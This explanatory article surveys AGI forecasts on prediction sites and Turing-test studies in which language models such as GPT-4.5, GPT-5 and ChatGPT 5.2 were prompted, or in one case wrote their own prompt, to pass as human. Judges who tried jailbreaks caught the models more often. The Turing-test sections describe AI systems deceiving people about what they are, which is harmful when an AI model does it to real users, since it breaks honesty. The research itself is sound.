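In December 2026 the strong-AGI median was within two weeks of its February 2025 value, but the forecast had become more optimistic. In February 2025 the crowd gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by October 2026. Ruling out arrival by December 2026, and changing nothing else, would have moved that forecast's median to around 2033 or 2034, but the crowd's actual median was April 2030.

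### Why was the Long Bet forecast so much higher?

According to the description of Manifold's *AGI When?* market, when the market opened Metaculus gave an 88 per cent chance that an AI would win the Kurzweil–Kapor wager before 2030, and its question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test had a median of July 2028. On 30 October 2025, Barnett's question on the wager was at 85 per cent, and the median for the long test had moved later, to 10 May 2029, with quartiles of November 2026 and October 2033. Both October forecasts predate the return to earlier dates in 2026, so they may have changed considerably since.

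The start of 2030 falls between that median and the upper quartile, so the smaller crowd gave an AI between a 50 and a 75 per cent chance of passing by then. Spreading the 25 percentage points evenly over the interval gives about 54 per cent. Forecasters usually put more probability near the median than far beyond it, so the figure was perhaps a little higher. Even so, the forecasts for the two questions differed by nearly 30 points, though both were about two-hour Turing tests.

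The Long Bet question had 525 forecasters and the other had 175, but the difference in numbers can't explain much on its own. A smaller crowd makes the median noisier but doesn't systematically lower it, and the median of 175 people drawn at random would almost never differ this much from that of the population they came from. But forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who seek out a question about expert judges may think harder about how an AI could fail.

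The 2022 test uses expert judges, which should lower its forecast somewhat relative to the wager's, but the wager's harder pass mark should have the opposite effect.

The deadline seems to deserve more weight. The wager has a final session in 2029, whereas the expert test takes place only if somebody organises it. If the two tests were equally hard and an AI had an 85 per cent chance of being able to pass either before 2030, a 65 per cent chance that somebody would hold the expert test in time would lower its forecast to about 55 per cent.

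Manifold's traders complicate all of these explanations, because they disagreed with Metaculus about the wager itself. In April 2025 they gave an AI a 58 per cent chance of passing by the end of 2029, and that November they gave it 52 per cent, according to the listing beside the market *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The two sites' forecasts were about 33 percentage points apart, even though the rules and deadline were the same. Evidently, the choice of forecasters and the way a site combines their views can matter as much as the wording of the test. Manifold uses play money, and a trader who thinks 52 per cent is too low has to leave some of it in the market for years to profit, which may keep the price from rising.

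### Forecasters outside Metaculus

In January 2023, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 31 per cent chance that an AI would pass their own version of the adversarial Turing test by 2030. Forecasters on the weak-AGI question had been less cautious the month before, with a median date of October 2027. Those on the strong-AGI question, which also required a robot, had given a lower chance in April 2022, at 25 per cent by 2032.

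In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The tournament's question on advanced AI resembled Metaculus' strong-AGI question and included a two-hour adversarial Turing test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians on 31 October 2022 as 2060 for the superforecasters, 2046 for the experts and 2040 for Metaculus' strong-AGI question. The superforecasters also gave about a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

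The Metaculus forecast has since moved a decade further from the superforecasters' forecast. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their later date seriously, but according to the same analysis, there is limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or long-range forecasts. Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament.

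### Forecasts that don't fit together

The Metaculus crowds also disagree with one another. One question is how many years will separate a pass of the silver Turing test from AGI. On 17 October 2025 its median was 1.33 years, with quartiles of 1.07 and 2.84. The weak-AGI question had a median of October 2027 and requires passing a test of the silver type, which suggests a pass by about then and AGI by early 2029. The strong-AGI median at the time was June 2033. The comparison is rough because medians don't add up exactly and only 41 people had forecast the gap. The gap question also opened in May 2020, before the strong-AGI question existed, so its forecasters may have had an easier kind of AGI in mind.

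A question with more forecasters has the same problem. On 26 October 2026 its 357 forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak-AGI median puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the strong-AGI median. In late 2025 the same calculation put it almost three years before strong AGI. A participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion had already called these forecasts inconsistent, and another blamed the questions' different criteria. The criteria could explain part of the inconsistency, since strong AGI requires a system to build a model car, and a superintelligent program might exist before anyone has connected it to a robot that could do so.

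## Did the chatbots pass, and how were the questions reread?

Chatbots have passed short Turing tests with lay judges. In conversations of five or 15 minutes, the judges did no better than chance at telling some suitably prompted models from humans. As of December 2026, there was no public record of anyone running the test Barnett described in 2022, in which experts on AI ask questions for two hours. Forecasters therefore had to decide how much they could infer about a long test from a short one. Metaculus also still had questions about a contest that had ended.

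### Five minutes and 15 minutes

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who began this work at UC San Diego, ran the best-known short tests, starting with a public online game. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they report that GPT-4 with its best prompt was judged human in 49.7 per cent of games. Real people were judged human in 66 per cent of games, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22 per cent.

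Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Each judge had five minutes with a single partner, either a person or a program. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and the real people 67 per cent. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to act like a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. The conference version, which has the same title (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with students, who judged the newer GPT-4o to be human 77 per cent of the time and real people 71 per cent.

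Judges were at chance in identifying GPT-4, but they judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4. In a two-party test like this, a judge can call every partner human or every partner a machine. Turing's three-party game removes this problem because the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used that format. Jones and Bergen posted the first results in March 2025 and published the study in the journal PNAS in May 2026. The five-minute games involved 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as confederate. Some models got only a minimal prompt telling them to convince the judge they were human, while others also got the persona of an introverted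 young person who knew internet culture. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

| AI | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28 | 42 | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26 | 47 | – |
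| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time with the persona and 36 per cent without it. The 15-minute replication had 205 participants and 396 games, and judges couldn't stop early. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

The change of model makes it hard to isolate the effect of the extra ten minutes. LLaMa gives the best comparison because it had the same persona and judges from the same site both times. Its rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are consistent with more time helping judges, which is a reason not to extrapolate from 15 minutes to two hours.

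The 73 per cent is also odd because it means the judges did worse than if they had tossed a coin. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) treats results like this as a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each partner with their own idea of a human, and GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than many real people did. The participants got no feedback between rounds, but on either view an expert who knew about the pattern could often be right by voting against first impressions, so GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a person even though it fooled these judges.

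### Stricter tests gave mixed results

In January 2025, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues got almost the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They set no time limit, and the games between a computer and a human averaged about 14 minutes. Of 37 judges, 36 identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. As a benchmark, they also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges identified the man.

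The prompt is a more likely cause than the longer conversations, because game length had no significant effect on whether judges were right. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and to seldom ask a question back, while Jones and Bergen used a casual persona. Their GPT-4o, which had no persona, also did badly. Temtsin and colleagues showed that one model with one prompt was easy to catch, which doesn't rule out a different model and prompt passing.

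Rahimov and colleagues tested the effect of the set-up by giving the same model an easy test and a harder one. In the easy test, a judge had two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the harder one, the judge had five minutes with an AI and a human side by side, and the judge and the human both earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge was right. Judges' accuracy rose from 44 to 71 per cent when the model had a persona, and from 68 to 93 per cent when it didn't. The time, format and pay all changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also very small, and only 31 judges faced its persona in the harder test.

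The longest known test took place in Finland in May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish because its training data would have contained much less Finnish than English. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Without those three, the result is compatible with a true accuracy between about 35 and 67 per cent.

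Judges in those games asked only about five questions on average, which is few for the games' length. Each participant judged one pair of partners while also answering another judge's questions. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they probed for the known limits of language models, but they tried this in only 14 per cent of their attempts.

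Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model was identified because it couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training, though it knew the slang and the facts. This is close to what Kapor predicted in 2002 about a machine that had only read about having a body.

### How far do these tests meet the criteria?

Barnett's 2022 question, the long, informed, adversarial one, is the furthest from anything researchers have tried.

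| Test | Length | Judges | Bonus for a correct verdict | Confederates' task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 or 15 minutes | Students and Prolific participants | No | Convince the judge they are human |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; about 14 minutes on average | University members, excluding AI experts | No | Help the judge |
| Rahimov and colleagues | 5 minutes in the harder test | Paid online workers | Yes | Help the judge, for the same bonus |
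| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes | Finnish volunteers | No | Answer as themselves, with minimal instructions |
| Barnett's 2022 criteria | At least two hours | Experts on AI and its failures | Not required; best efforts | Prove they are human, as experts on AI |

GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa reached Barnett's pass mark in the three-party study because judges ranked each of them above the human in at least half of their verdicts. The study didn't meet his conditions on length and expertise. The confederates had the right aim but weren't experts who would know which answers are difficult for a machine.

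The strong-AGI question doesn't require expert judges, but the test must last two hours and the judges must be told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Participants in the strong-AGI test can also send audio files, so a judge could ask for a voice message. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of speech systems, judges still took the best system in English for human only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for human speakers.

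None of these experiments could settle the Long Bet question, which depends on the wager's own session. The weak-AGI and silver questions resemble the experiments much more closely because their standard comes from the Loebner Prize.

### What counts as a Loebner test without the Loebner Prize?

In January 2020 the Turing test was one of the weak-AGI question's four tasks. By 7 May 2023, when the LessWrong user hold_my_fish posted *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, it looked like the hardest. The user thought a fine-tuned GPT-4 would probably look human on the contest's selection questions, but that existing chatbots were far from ready for a final.

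The author had also played Human or Not, an online game with two-minute chats, and found that even an unpractised judge could typically spot the bot. Other players did worse, and according to Jones and Bergen, people in a large study of such two-minute chats identified language models only 60 per cent of the time. At the time of the post, Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance that a system would meet all the weak-AGI criteria by July 2024, which the author found hard to imagine. A commenter suggested that AI might first learn to do AI research and then improve quickly enough to pass. July 2024 passed without the question resolving.

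The three-party results weakened the claim that the Turing test was the main obstacle to "weak AGI". On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader who bet against it instead named the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. GPT-4.5, which did best in the five-minute games, is hard to check against that requirement because OpenAI had withdrawn it before the 15-minute replication, and outside researchers could no longer easily try it on the other tasks.

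Whether the Turing test part is already met depends on how closely a substitute must resemble the contest. If each of four judges independently had a 73 per cent chance of choosing GPT-4.5 as the human, it would have fooled at least two of them, enough for silver, about 94 per cent of the time. With a 59 per cent chance per judge, GPT-5 would have done so about 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo, as Temtsin and colleagues prompted it, would have done so less than 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that Loebner judges would have been as easy to fool as the people in the experiments, but they would probably have been harder to fool because they had 25 minutes per pair and were there to catch machines.

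Resolving the silver question required a decision on this point. An administrator could have resolved it Yes on the 2025 results by citing the contest's own five-minute rounds, or No by strictly requiring the 2018 format, which no published experiment had reproduced. In December 2024, before the three-party study appeared, Metaculus listed the question as closed and "waiting to be resolved". No later record of the outcome or the reason for it has been found.

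Metaculus administrators resolved the question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as Ambiguous and gave no reason on the question page. Because the question depended on an award from a defunct contest, its resolution is not evidence of whether a chatbot could have won.

### Would the long test be different?

Forecasters disagreed about what the short tests showed. Soon after the three-party results appeared, a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* market acknowledged that five minutes was far less than the required two hours, but called the study strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Another trader, who had tried the test online, thought the participants were poor judges. Someone else agreed, and understood a high-quality test to mean one with AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as confederates,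 and hours for each interview.

Commenters had a similar argument under *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One didn't want to say AI had passed until it met conditions like those of the strict Metaculus test. This commenter had caught an AI online by asking how many words were in the question, which it miscounted twice. Another replied that Turing had written about an average interrogator and five minutes, and that AI had now met that standard. The first commenter conceded the point about the name, but still thought the stricter test was a better sign of AGI. Turing's later remarks give the second commenter less support. Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 he wanted judges who were not experts on machines, but expected it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

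There is little evidence on whether experts make better judges. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, people who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, but the later studies found no such effect. Those studies asked lay participants to rate their own knowledge, which is a poor substitute for recruiting specialists. In the three-party study, judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few judges did either, but a specialist would probably try both early on. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes selecting judges more directly, by holding a preliminary round and using only the people who are best at spotting machines.

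An AI also has to hide what it knows. The LessWrong author expected that fine-tuning, or perhaps just a good prompt, would be enough for this, and in short conversations a prompt was enough. Still, judges in the three-party study were unusually accurate when they picked a partner as human because that partner didn't know something. Over two hours, the AI would have to be consistent about what it claimed not to know, while experts looked for gaps in its knowledge that no real person would have.

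Some traders doubted that a suitable AI would exist, because developers train models to be honest about what they are. One sold their shares in *AGI When?* partly for this reason, expecting constraints on the leading models to delay a pass by years. The experiments count against the claim that no suitable AI would exist, since GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all posed as people when prompted. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggested that models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so on their own. The Finnish test suggests that this had changed by 2026. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. An expert might still expose a model by asking for something its developers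 have trained it to refuse, so the traders' worry is more relevant to the long test.

### Being able to pass and having passed

Even if an AI could pass a two-hour test with experts, somebody would have to arrange it. A test with ten judges and five confederates, as in the example for Barnett's pass mark, would take up at least 15 experts for an afternoon. A large AI company could easily afford that, but passing would bring it publicity about how well its product deceives people. A trader on Manifold asked when the tests would happen, and how anyone could know that existing AI wouldn't already pass. Another replied that there probably weren't any planned.

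The questions differ on whether an AI must actually take the test. *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI capable of passing exists, even if nobody tests it. The weak-AGI and strong-AGI questions can also resolve on the basis of an untested AI, but Barnett's 2022 question and the Long Bet question require an actual pass.

Suppose a company released an AI in 2027 that could pass the long test but didn't say so, and a university first tested it in 2029. *AGI When?* should resolve to 2027, though traders might not agree on that until after the test. Barnett's 2022 question would resolve to the date in 2029 when the university published the result. A forecaster who correctly predicted the AI's abilities would still be two years off on Barnett's question unless they also predicted when somebody would organise a test.

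The wager at least has a test session due in 2029, but traders disagreed about what would happen there. One thought Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet, because nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. The same trader thought the bet could end without a test if either man conceded. Kurzweil might concede because no company had built an AI that would lie as required, or Kapor might if he came to believe that AI was clever enough to pass and that only its honesty training prevented it.
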